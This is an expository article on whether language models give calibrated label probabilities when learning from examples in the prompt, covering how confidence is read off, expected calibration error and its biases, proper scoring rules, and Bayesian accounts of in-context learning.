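# Whether Off-the-Shelf Language Models Give Calibrated Probabilities When They Learn from Examples in the Prompt

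## What it means for a model's confidence to match the data

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the prompt contains a few labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one, the model gives a probability for each possible label. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the labels are correct. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

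Researchers disagree about whether a language model's confidence matches the data without special preparation. Training rewards a model for assigning each possible next token its true probability, so one might expect the probabilities it gives to labels to be accurate too. Some experiments find that they are, but many others find overconfidence, probabilities skewed toward one label, or predictions that change with the order of the examples. Researchers also disagree about whether predictions approach the true frequencies as examples accumulate, whether they are consistent with one another, and how later training and written reasoning affect them. Some of the disagreement is confusion, because people use "calibrated" for different properties and measure them in different ways.

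### From next tokens to labels

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To generate text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

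A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, chat or reason, which makes it a post-trained model. Meta's LLaMA, for example, is a base model, and other groups trained it further on instructions and dialogues to make Alpaca and Vicuna. An off-the-shelf model is a model of either kind used as released, with no additional training or fitted correction for the task.

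In-context learning adapts a model to a task by putting examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the prompt as a string x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, ending with an x that has no y. In a sentiment task, each x is a sentence from a film review and each y is a label such as "positive" or "negative". The model's prediction is its probability distribution over what comes after the last x. A prompt with k examples is a k-shot prompt. Zhang and colleagues used zero to eight examples, sampled from the training data for each test question.

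### Reading off a confidence

A prediction's confidence is the probability the model gives to its top answer. There are several ways to measure this probability, and they can give different values.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to look at the probabilities of the label tokens. For a yes-or-no question, Zhang and colleagues extract the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These seldom add up to one, since the model gives some probability to other tokens, such as "Maybe" or a line break. The usual remedy is to divide each probability by their sum. If "Yes" has 0.56 and "No" has 0.24, dividing both by 0.80 gives 0.70 and 0.30. This rescaling is harmless when the labels hold most of the probability. When they hold only 0.02 and 0.01, it still gives "Yes" 0.67, even though the model put 97% of its probability on other tokens.

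A label's probability is harder to compute when the label is longer than one token. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, give the example of "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which start with the same token. They arrange the labels as a tree of tokens and run the model at the branching points. A label's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path.

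Someone who cannot see a model's token probabilities can estimate them by giving it the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If the model's real probability for a label is 0.7, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of 0.10, so 0.6 or 0.8 would be unsurprising. Dhar and colleagues also used 20 samples, to get a deliberately rough stand-in for the true values. The counts estimate the model's own probabilities only at a sampling temperature of 1, because other temperatures sharpen or flatten the distribution before sampling.

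A model can also be asked to state its confidence. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, describe prompts that request a percentage, or a word on a scale from "lowest" to "highest". Unlike a token probability, a stated probability is itself generated text. Next-token training ties the probability of the token "positive" to how often "positive" follows similar text, but it does not directly tie a stated "85%" to how often the accompanying answer is right. Geng and colleagues note that researchers have observed mismatches in practice. However, Tian and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that asking can work better than reading the token probabilities.

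A researcher's choice among these methods depends on the model. Anyone can run a model with open weights and read every probability. Commercial models are used through an interface that returns only what the company chooses, and the newest ones tend to return less. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced log probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, for Gemini models on its cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported that the feature still worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the two newer models. The reply was that models in the 3 series no longer return log probabilities.

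Whether OpenAI provides log probabilities depends on the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists them as unsupported by GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the request for log probabilities unless they set a model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Sol does not offer that setting, which leaves GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Even these models may not return enough log probabilities for rescaling. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the log probability of the token that GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 had drawn, but their requests for the runner-up tokens, which rescaling requires, often failed.

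Software written for OpenAI's interface can call Claude models through a compatibility layer that Anthropic provides. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores the log-probability setting and always leaves the corresponding output empty. It also rejects temperatures below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later. That restriction suits estimating probabilities by sampling, but the Claude 5 models write out reasoning by default, so the counts of sampled answers average over many different trains of reasoning.

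The strongest commercial models are also the hardest to test directly. Zhang and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Dhar and colleagues included one proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and say they left out others because of cost and the limited log probabilities available.

### Calibration and its usual measure

Researchers judge a model's probabilities by at least three standards, and often call all of them calibration. The standards are calibration itself, a match with the true distribution of the labels, and agreement with Bayes' rule. Calibration itself is the least demanding, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, confidence calibration in Zhang and colleagues' terms, concerns only the top answer. It requires that, for every value p, among the predictions whose highest probability is p, the top answer is right a fraction p of the time. Canonical calibration,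 the stronger form, applies the same requirement to the whole list of probabilities. If a model always outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three labels whose real frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, it has confidence calibration but not canonical calibration.

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the condition for every p. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), gets round this by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

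ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. In an example with 100 predictions, 60 have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of these are right, so their accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, so their accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

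The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If 28 of the forty predictions in the example were right instead, the model would be overconfident by 0.1 in one bin and underconfident by 0.1 in the other, for an ECE of 0.10. If the same hundred predictions were put into one wide bin, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.76, for an ECE of 0.02. The ECE falls because errors of opposite sign cancel within the wide bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) cites an earlier result that any binned measure understates the true error even with unlimited data.

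Small samples have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 predictions at a confidence of 0.7, its accuracy will differ from 0.7 by about 0.08 on average, purely by chance. With 2,000 predictions, the average difference is about 0.008. The formula takes absolute values, so differences in separate bins never cancel. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the usual estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. On a test of 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins, such a model can have an ECE of several percentage points. Averaging over repeated tests, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten bins and ten runs per experiment, reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

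Several methods make estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) more reliable. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found empirically that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias and used them to find an optimal number of bins, both for equal-width bins and for bins with equal numbers of predictions. Dhar and colleagues report a smooth ECE, which replaces hard bins with a weighted average over neighbouring confidences. The estimator in *V-ECE* fits a correction to the model's probabilities and measures how much it improves them on held-out data, so a badly fitted correction can only make the estimate too low. These methods are sensible, but because of them, ECE figures from different papers are often not comparable,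 and a difference of a point or two on a small test set deserves little weight.

### What a calibrated model can still get wrong

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give the wrong probability for every input, a limitation that better estimation would not fix. Suppose a task has two equally sized groups of inputs. The true chance of a positive label is 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and a model outputs 0.7 every time. Averaged over both groups, 70% of labels are positive, so the model is perfectly calibrated, even though 0.7 is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

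Distribution match, the stronger property that this model lacks, means that for each input the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the labels. A model with this property is also calibrated, because if every input that receives 0.7 has a true rate of 0.7, then 70% of those labels will be positive. But a model can be calibrated without matching the distribution. A model's label prior is the share of probability it gives each label before it takes the particular input into account. If that prior equals the real share of each label and the model gives those same probabilities for every input, the model is calibrated but useless for telling inputs apart. Zhang and colleagues found a milder case, in which LLaMA-30B with no examples in its prompt had an ECE of only 0.048 on a set of common-sense questions but got just 36% of them right.

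Log loss separates models that ECE cannot. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually occurred, which is the quantity that likelihood training minimises, and on average it is lowest for a model that outputs the true probabilities. The extra log loss that a model pays, on average, for predicting with a distribution q when p is true is the KL divergence, the sum over labels of p × ln(p/q). For the group with a true rate of 0.9, a prediction of 0.7 costs

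0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

and for the group at 0.5 it costs about 0.087. The calibrated model therefore pays around 0.10 per prediction for failing to tell the groups apart.

Few data sets can be used to check distribution match, because most have only one label for each input, which is not enough to estimate how often each label occurs for that input. Dhar and colleagues include the true distribution of labels given the input in their statement of the problem, but they describe it as unknown and evaluate calibration. That is a reasonable choice, but a good calibration score does not show that the model's probabilities match the true distribution. Checking for a match requires either many labels for the same input or an artificial task in which the experimenter sets the rates.

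### The posterior predictive

Matching the true distribution is also an unfair standard for a model that has seen only a few examples. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads in eight of ten flips, the ideal forecast for the next flip is the coin's true probability of heads, but ten flips aren't enough to determine it, so any forecaster could give it only by luck.

Bayesian statistics has an answer to what a forecaster should do meanwhile. Start with a prior belief about the bias, update it on the flips by Bayes' rule, and average the chance of heads over all the biases in proportion to how plausible they now are. The result is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation after the update. Under a uniform prior, where every bias θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, the plausibility of θ after h heads in n flips is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The average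 of θ under those weights is

(1 + heads) / (2 + flips)

so eight heads in ten flips give 9/12 = 0.75. The formula behaves as if the forecaster had seen one extra head and one extra tail before the start. With no flips it gives 1/2. With 80 heads in 100 it gives 81/102, or about 0.794, by which point the prior hardly matters.

If the coin's true bias is 0.9, a forecast of 0.75 is well short of a distribution match, and it is not calibrated for that coin, which will keep landing heads 90% of the time. The forecast is calibrated across a large supply of coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each is flipped ten times, those that show eight heads will land heads on the next flip in 75% of cases. Without more flips, a forecaster who knows how the biases are spread can do no better. Geng and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty from inherent randomness and uncertainty from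 lack of knowledge. The 0.75 reflects both, because the bias is unknown and the flip would be uncertain even if it were known.

The correct prediction depends on the prior. After 8 heads in 10 flips, a uniform prior gives 0.75, but someone whose belief that most coins are close to fair is worth 50 heads and 50 tails should answer (50 + 8) / (100 + 10), or about 0.53. A language model that outputs 0.53 may be handling the evidence badly, or it may equally have learned from its training text that coins are usually fair. The model's prior is unknown, so a departure from 0.75 does not by itself show an error. For any given prior, however, Bayes' rule constrains how predictions fit together. For example, the flips are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the prediction should depend only on the counts of heads and tails.

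### Known tasks and new distributions

The coin also differs from most of the tasks people use to test language models. A model trained on a large part of the internet has learned from many film reviews. When a prompt contains four labelled reviews and a fifth without a label, the examples mostly identify a task the model already knows, by showing that the question is about sentiment and that the answers are "positive" and "negative" rather than "good" and "bad". The model's probability for a lukewarm review can come almost entirely from training.

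Training cannot teach a model an invented rule, the bias an experimenter has just chosen for a coin, or the share of complaints among one shop's letters last month. The model has to learn the new distribution from the examples in the prompt and base its probability on their counts.

Real prompts can involve some of each. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small LLaMA model film reviews, accuracy rose from 74% with one example to 95% with eight different ones. When they repeated a single example instead, accuracy was 82% with one method of repetition and 61% with another. So even on a familiar task, the model got more than a format from the examples, though the result doesn't show whether it learned something new or could better identify which of its existing knowledge to use.

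A model could have a very low expected calibration error (ECE) on film reviews without learning any frequencies from its prompt, and still fail to estimate a coin's bias from example flips. Good calibration on a familiar benchmark is mainly evidence of what the model learned in training. Only tasks with unfamiliar rates can show whether it can learn a probability from examples.

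## The argument that likelihood training should produce calibrated predictions

The argument for expecting calibration begins with the quantity that developers minimise when they train a base model. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the model passages of text and adjusts its weights to lower the average log loss on each next token. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the objective as

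E[ −log p_θ(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ) ]

where x₁ to xₖ are the tokens so far, xₖ₊₁ is the token that follows, θ stands for the model's weights, and E is an average over the training text. A model with the lowest possible loss on fresh text would output the true probabilities. Real models fall short of that, but there are good reasons to think they could be calibrated anyway.

### Why log loss is lowest at the true probabilities

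Suppose a label is positive with true probability p and a model outputs q. The expected log loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its derivative is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at exactly q = p. If p is 0.7, an output of 0.7 costs 0.611 on average, an output of 0.6 costs 0.632 and an output of 0.9 costs 0.765. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones.)

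The same holds for any number of labels. Adding and subtracting the term Σ p ln p gives

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, the loss that even a perfect forecaster incurs because the labels are partly random. The second is the KL divergence. A model cannot change the entropy, so it can lower its log loss only by lowering the KL divergence, which is zero only when q equals p.

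Statisticians call a loss proper if the true probabilities minimise its expected value, and strictly proper if nothing else does. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) splits the expected value of every proper loss into an entropy and a divergence that is never negative. For the logarithmic score, these are Shannon's entropy and the KL divergence, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) also notes. Squared loss is strictly proper too, with an expected value of p(1 − p) + (p − q)² for true probability p and prediction q. The absolute difference between label and prediction is not proper. With p = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a model trained on it would learn to assign probability 1 to a label that is right only 70% of the time.

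*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes from this split that likelihood training naturally promotes calibration, as long as the training data represent the task. That condition is demanding for two reasons. First, the "true" probabilities are those of the training text, so if people online often label sarcastic reviews as positive, the best next-token predictor will too. Second, the training text is finite. The exact minimiser of the loss on it is the empirical next-token distribution, the share of times each token followed a given context. Most long contexts occur only once, so for those contexts the minimiser would assign probability 1 to whichever token came next. The argument therefore requires a low loss on new text, which memorising the training text does not provide.

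### Calibration without a perfect model

No real model outputs the true probability of every token, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibration requires much less. The paper considers a predictor that outputs a probability that a binary label is 1. A remapping is a rule for replacing each output with another number, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6 and leaving other outputs alone. Claim 2.1 states that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping lowers its expected loss.

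Suppose first that f is calibrated, and take all the inputs for which it outputs some value v. A fraction v of their labels are 1, so predicting v minimizes a proper loss averaged over these inputs, and replacing v with κ(v) cannot lower it. This holds for every v, so no κ lowers the overall average. Now suppose that f is not calibrated. Then for some of its outputs v, the actual frequency r(v) of label 1 differs from v. Let κ(v) = r(v) for every v. Because the loss is strictly proper, this remapping lowers the average loss wherever r(v) differs from v and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, so the overall average falls.

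For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to predictions that are right 60% of the time, changing 0.7 to 0.6 lowers its log loss by about 0.023 nats per prediction. If no such change can lower a model's loss, the model is calibrated, however poor its predictions are in other ways. The earlier model that outputs 0.7 for two groups of inputs with different true rates is an example, because a remapping depends only on the output and so cannot separate the groups.

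A neural network will never be optimal against every conceivable remapping, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. They allow only gentle remappings of the form v + η(v), where η is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than v does. The post-processing gap is the largest drop in squared loss that such a remapping can achieve. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible value of

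E[ (y − f(x)) × η(f(x)) ]

over all 1-Lipschitz functions η with values between −1 and 1. The function η acts as a weighting that picks out ranges of confidence where the errors lean the same way, so the measure needs no bins. The two quantities bound each other:

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

Both bounds follow from expanding the squared loss after a remapping:

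E[(y − f − η)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²]

Adding η to the predictions f lowers the expected squared loss by 2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²], which is at most twice the smooth calibration error. For the lower bound, take any allowed η, let β = E[(y − f)η], and add βη to the predictions instead. Because |η| ≤ 1, this lowers the loss by at least 2β² − β² = β². For example, a model that always assigns probability 0.7 to its answer and is right 60% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, and the best remapping lowers its squared loss by 0.01, the square of that error.

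For log loss, the remapping acts on the log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), and the smooth calibration error is at most the square root of half the gap. This is a weak guarantee unless the gap is tiny. If a remapping could still lower the loss by 0.02 nats per prediction, the calibration error could be as high as 0.1. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the gap has to be under 0.0002 nats.

### Which models leave no easy gains

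Minimising a proper loss, even perfectly, does not guarantee a calibrated model. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds. In their example, half the data have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that.

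The best logistic curve rises smoothly through these steps and reaches about 0.81 at x = 1. When it outputs a probability between 0.19 and 0.81, the real frequency is 50%, and when it outputs more than 0.81, the real frequency is 100%. Remapping its outputs could fix this, but the remapped curve would not be a straight line in the log-odds, so logistic regression cannot produce it. Logistic regression can represent a model that always outputs 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated on these data, but minimising the loss selects the sloping curve instead because it predicts better overall.

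Deep networks are more flexible and can compute a gentle remapping of one number with a few extra layers. If a remapping would noticeably lower the loss on fresh data, developers could therefore get the same gain by adding layers and training further. Błasiok and colleagues expect that the makers of the best models have already made improvements this easy. They prove a version of this for training that minimises squared loss plus a penalty of λ times the model's complexity. If a remapping adds at most 1 to the complexity, it adds at most λ to the penalty, so the model that minimises the total cannot have a post-processing gap above λ or a smooth calibration error above √λ. It is unknown whether ordinary training behaves as if it had such a penalty. They also suggest that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, may find simple remappings by itself, but they call this idea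 speculative.

This account is also consistent with the poor calibration of image classifiers from around 2017, which were deep networks trained on a proper loss. Błasiok and colleagues explain that developers trained them on small data sets until they fitted the training labels almost perfectly, so the training loss was very different from the loss on new images. Many language models are trained on each document only about once, so their loss on each training passage is close to their loss on new text. The argument is therefore stronger for language models than for those classifiers, which gave deep learning its reputation for overconfidence.

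Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, adapted the result to language models. They considered adjustments that add a number to the log probability of some answers and then renormalise. For example, subtracting about 0.44 from the log probability of a top label with 70% confidence lowers its confidence to 60%. A model is locally loss-optimal for a family of adjustments if none of them lowers its log loss. They proved that a model is confidence-calibrated on a set of questions exactly when it is locally loss-optimal, on those questions, for adjustments that depend only on its confidence in its top answer. Applying the theorem to real models requires assuming that pretraining leaves no reduction in loss that would be easy for the model to learn. The adjustment looks easy to learn for a one-token label, since the model already computes that token's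 probability. Nakkiran and colleagues also extended the argument to the meaning of whole answers, where the model must in effect predict its own answer before writing it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a weaker conclusion from an even simpler adjustment. Take all the responses to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by s and renormalise. If the model gives these responses a total probability of a, and their true total is b, the loss changes by

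−b ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)a)

and the derivative at s = 1 is a − b. Unless the totals match, a small change in s lowers the loss. Almost any language model can approximate such a rescaling, so training should bring the two totals close together. But this checks a single threshold, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that spreads its probability evenly over all strings passes it too.

### Prompts as samples from a mixture of tasks

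The argument so far concerns single predictions. In-context learning complicates it, because the right probability for the next label depends on what the earlier examples reveal about the task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) originated the account of how next-token training could handle this dependence.

They start from the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. A collection of short biographies tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and anyone predicting the next word does better by working out which kind of document it is. In their model of pretraining, nature first draws a hidden concept for each document and then generates the document's tokens from that concept. Given a prompt, the probability of an output is then

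p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the posterior predictive again, but it averages over concepts instead of a coin's possible biases. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", most of the weight falls on a concept that links names with nationalities, so the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" should be "Polish".

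Nobody has to build Bayes' rule into the model for this to happen. If the text comes from a mixture of tasks, the true probability of the next token given everything before it is the posterior predictive, so that is what minimises the log loss. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, wrote out the proof for models trained on small data sets drawn from randomly chosen tasks. Averaged over data sets D and new inputs x, the training loss equals

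E[ KL( p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D) ) ] + constant

where p is the posterior predictive and q is the model's prediction. A model flexible enough to represent p would therefore match it exactly at the minimum. They also tested this with transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. On Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions for which the exact answer is known, the transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from it.

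A small example shows what the account predicts. Suppose the training text contains two tasks that look the same until labels appear. Task A makes up 70% of the text and yields label 1 with probability 0.9. Task B makes up the other 30% and yields label 1 with probability 0.2. Before any labels, the best prediction is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

If the first label is 1, the probability that the task is A rises to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91, and the best prediction for the second label is

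0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.2 ≈ 0.84

Further labels move the prediction as follows.

| Labels so far | Probability of task A | Best prediction for label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.995 | 0.90 |

These predictions are calibrated over the mixture. Of 1,000 documents, 690 should begin with a 1, with 630 from task A and 60 from task B. The second label should also be a 1 for 567 of those task A documents and 12 of those task B documents, which is 579 out of 690, or 84%.

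The predictions are not calibrated for either task alone. In task A, label 1 comes up 90% of the time, so predictions of 0.69 and then 0.84 are underconfident. In task B it comes up 20% of the time, so the same predictions are badly overconfident. Two researchers who each tested this ideal model on a different task would report opposite errors, although the model has made the best possible use of its information. More examples soon shrink both errors. After five labels from task B, one 1 and four 0s, the prediction is already 0.20.

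### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

The example contains two different reasons for a prediction to be wrong. The model might handle the evidence badly, or the evidence might not yet settle which task it is. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the two exactly. They study prompts made of numerical inputs and outputs, where the goal is to predict the value of an unknown function at a new input, and they measure error by squared loss. Their identity is

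risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. The posterior variance is how uncertain the right answer remains for a forecaster who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The two add because the ideal prediction is the average of the possible answers given the prompt, so its errors average to zero.

The split applies to the two-task example if the quantity to predict is the task's own rate, 0.9 or 0.2. With no labels, the ideal prediction of 0.69 has an expected squared error of 0.103. After one label, the ideal prediction's error falls to 0.053 on average. All of this error is posterior variance, which only more examples can reduce. If a model predicts 0.95 after a single 1, when the ideal prediction is 0.84, it adds a Bayes gap of about 0.012, which better training could remove.

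Wakayama and Suzuki bound each part. With N training prompts of p examples each, and a network that uses m features, the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of an example and α describes how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the data. Thus more features help only if there is enough training data to fit them. The part of the posterior variance due to not knowing the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, provided each example favours the true type on average. What remains is roughly the difficulty of the task for someone who already knows its type.

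Their experiments agree with this. They trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks for which the exact Bayesian answer is known. With enough training, the transformers' error closely followed the ideal predictor's, and after a few examples it approached the error of a predictor told the task type in advance. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises work by Reuter and colleagues, who compared transformers with standard methods of Bayesian computation on several families of synthetic problems and found that the transformers often matched those methods.

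These experiments make a strong case that transformers can learn to behave like Bayesian forecasters, but the experimenters trained the models on the same kind of prompt they used in the tests. Wakayama and Suzuki infer that large language models have seen so much text that essentially only the posterior variance remains. That does not follow, because N counts training prompts from the same mixture as the test prompts, and nobody knows how much ordinary text qualifies. Their theorem on mismatched data shows that changing the inputs enlarges the Bayes gap by at most an amount proportional to the size of the change, but it assumes that the mixture of tasks stays the same. The proof of the bound on the gap also uses a simplified transformer that, unlike a real language model, averages its examples and so ignores their order.

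### Rare prompts and unfamiliar tasks

The weakest step in the argument is the move from an average over training text to a particular set of prompts. Suppose that 1% of the predictions a model makes with 70% confidence occur in few-shot prompts, where it is right only 60% of the time. If it is right about 70.1% of the time in all other text, these predictions are calibrated overall, and replacing 70% with any other single value would not lower the model's average loss. But the model is still overconfident by ten points when it makes these predictions in few-shot prompts, which are the ones the researcher cares about.

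A remapping that applied only to few-shot prompts would lower the loss very slightly. If labels in such prompts are one in a million training tokens, the ten-point error adds about 0.00000002 nats per token to the loss. Training seems unlikely to find every improvement that small. Models may still be calibrated on rare prompts, because what they learned from quizzes, tables and lists in ordinary text may carry over. But that would depend on how networks generalise, and the loss does not guarantee it.

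Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Their theorem requires local loss optimality on each test set separately. They assume this holds, and consider the assumption plausible if the test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. That seems fair for trivia questions, but it is much less plausible for a rule that an experimenter has just invented.

Xie and colleagues also note that few-shot prompts are improbable under the training distribution because they join separate examples. A biography, for instance, rarely jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". They prove that the model's top answer still converges to the best one as examples accumulate, if the true concept is distinct enough from the alternatives. But the theorem covers only which answer ranks first, so a model could satisfy it while giving a probability of 0.99 to answers that are right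 60% of the time.

Experiments by Xie and colleagues also show that models with similar average loss can differ in how well they learn in context. The researchers trained small models on an artificial language with five hidden concepts. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text, 1.33, but got 81% and 85% of few-shot answers right. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but got 96% right. These figures measure accuracy rather than calibration, but they make it risky to infer the quality of a model's few-shot predictions from its loss on text.

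A task missing from the training mixture causes a deeper problem, which even an ideal predictor would have. If a prompt in the earlier example with tasks A and B contains labels that are 1 with probability 0.6, neither task fits, but A fits better, because the KL divergence from the true rate is 0.31 for A and 0.38 for B. As examples accumulate, Bayes' rule puts nearly all the weight on A, and the prediction settles near 0.9. More examples therefore make the model more overconfident, even though it has minimised its training loss perfectly. Xie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the prompt's concept is in the training mixture. When they prompted a trained model with five new concepts, in-context learning failed.

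Real training text covers far more than two rates, so a language model's implicit prior is probably broad enough to avoid such a stark failure on a simple coin. Whether it is broad enough for other tasks has to be tested. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which pretrained language models violated conditions that Bayesian predictions must satisfy, and concludes that the models' in-context updating is not Bayesian in general.

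### Small errors in long answers

The argument is strongest for the next token. Errors compound in an answer of many tokens because the model always continues human text in training but continues its own text in use. One slightly odd word makes the context slightly unfamiliar, which makes the next prediction less reliable.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this effect. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates, which is its average log loss on its own output, equals its log loss on human text. If the entropy is higher, the model is less certain about its own writing than its performance on human writing warrants. They cite a bound by Braverman and colleagues (2020): for a model with a KL divergence of ε from the true distribution, the entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as

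ε + √(εt)

With ε = 0.01, this allows a difference of 0.11 at the first token and 1.01 at the hundredth. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) also notes that, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy error gives little control over long generations.

The worst case need not occur, but Cao and colleagues found substantial drift in practice. They tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on continuing Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. Larger models did only a little better on prose, where the error fell roughly as model size to the power −0.05, compared with −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold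 would take ten billion times as much data.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare tokens. A model that has seen a token only once in training may generate it and then have little basis for predicting what comes next. Prose has a long tail of rare words and ideas, so a larger data set always brings in new ones that appear just once. Code has a shorter tail, so scale helps more.

This drift weakens the argument when the model generates long labels or written explanations, but not when the label is a single token, because then there is no earlier output to go wrong. Base models are too uncertain when they generate long texts, whereas most complaints about language models concern overconfidence. The usual remedies are to sample at a lower temperature or to train the model further on instructions. Both reduced the entropy in these experiments, but they also raised the log loss on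 human text, and the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues proved that a procedure could in principle correct the entropy without raising the log loss, but it would be impractical because it would need a separate predictor of future entropy for every candidate token at every step.

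## The evidence that base models are calibrated when given examples

A model can be uncertain how to word an answer but confident in the answer itself. When asked for the capital of France, it may spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" while giving almost none to any other city. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measured confidence in the meaning of an answer, regardless of wording, and found that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly after five examples. This is the strongest evidence that models give calibrated probabilities when they learn from examples, but the examples do little to reveal the answers to the questions tested.

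### Confidence in a meaning

For each question, Nakkiran and colleagues gave a model the same prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. They took the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the samples as its confidence. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer is Paris with a confidence of 0.70. A model is semantically calibrated if its answers with a confidence of 0.70 are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level.

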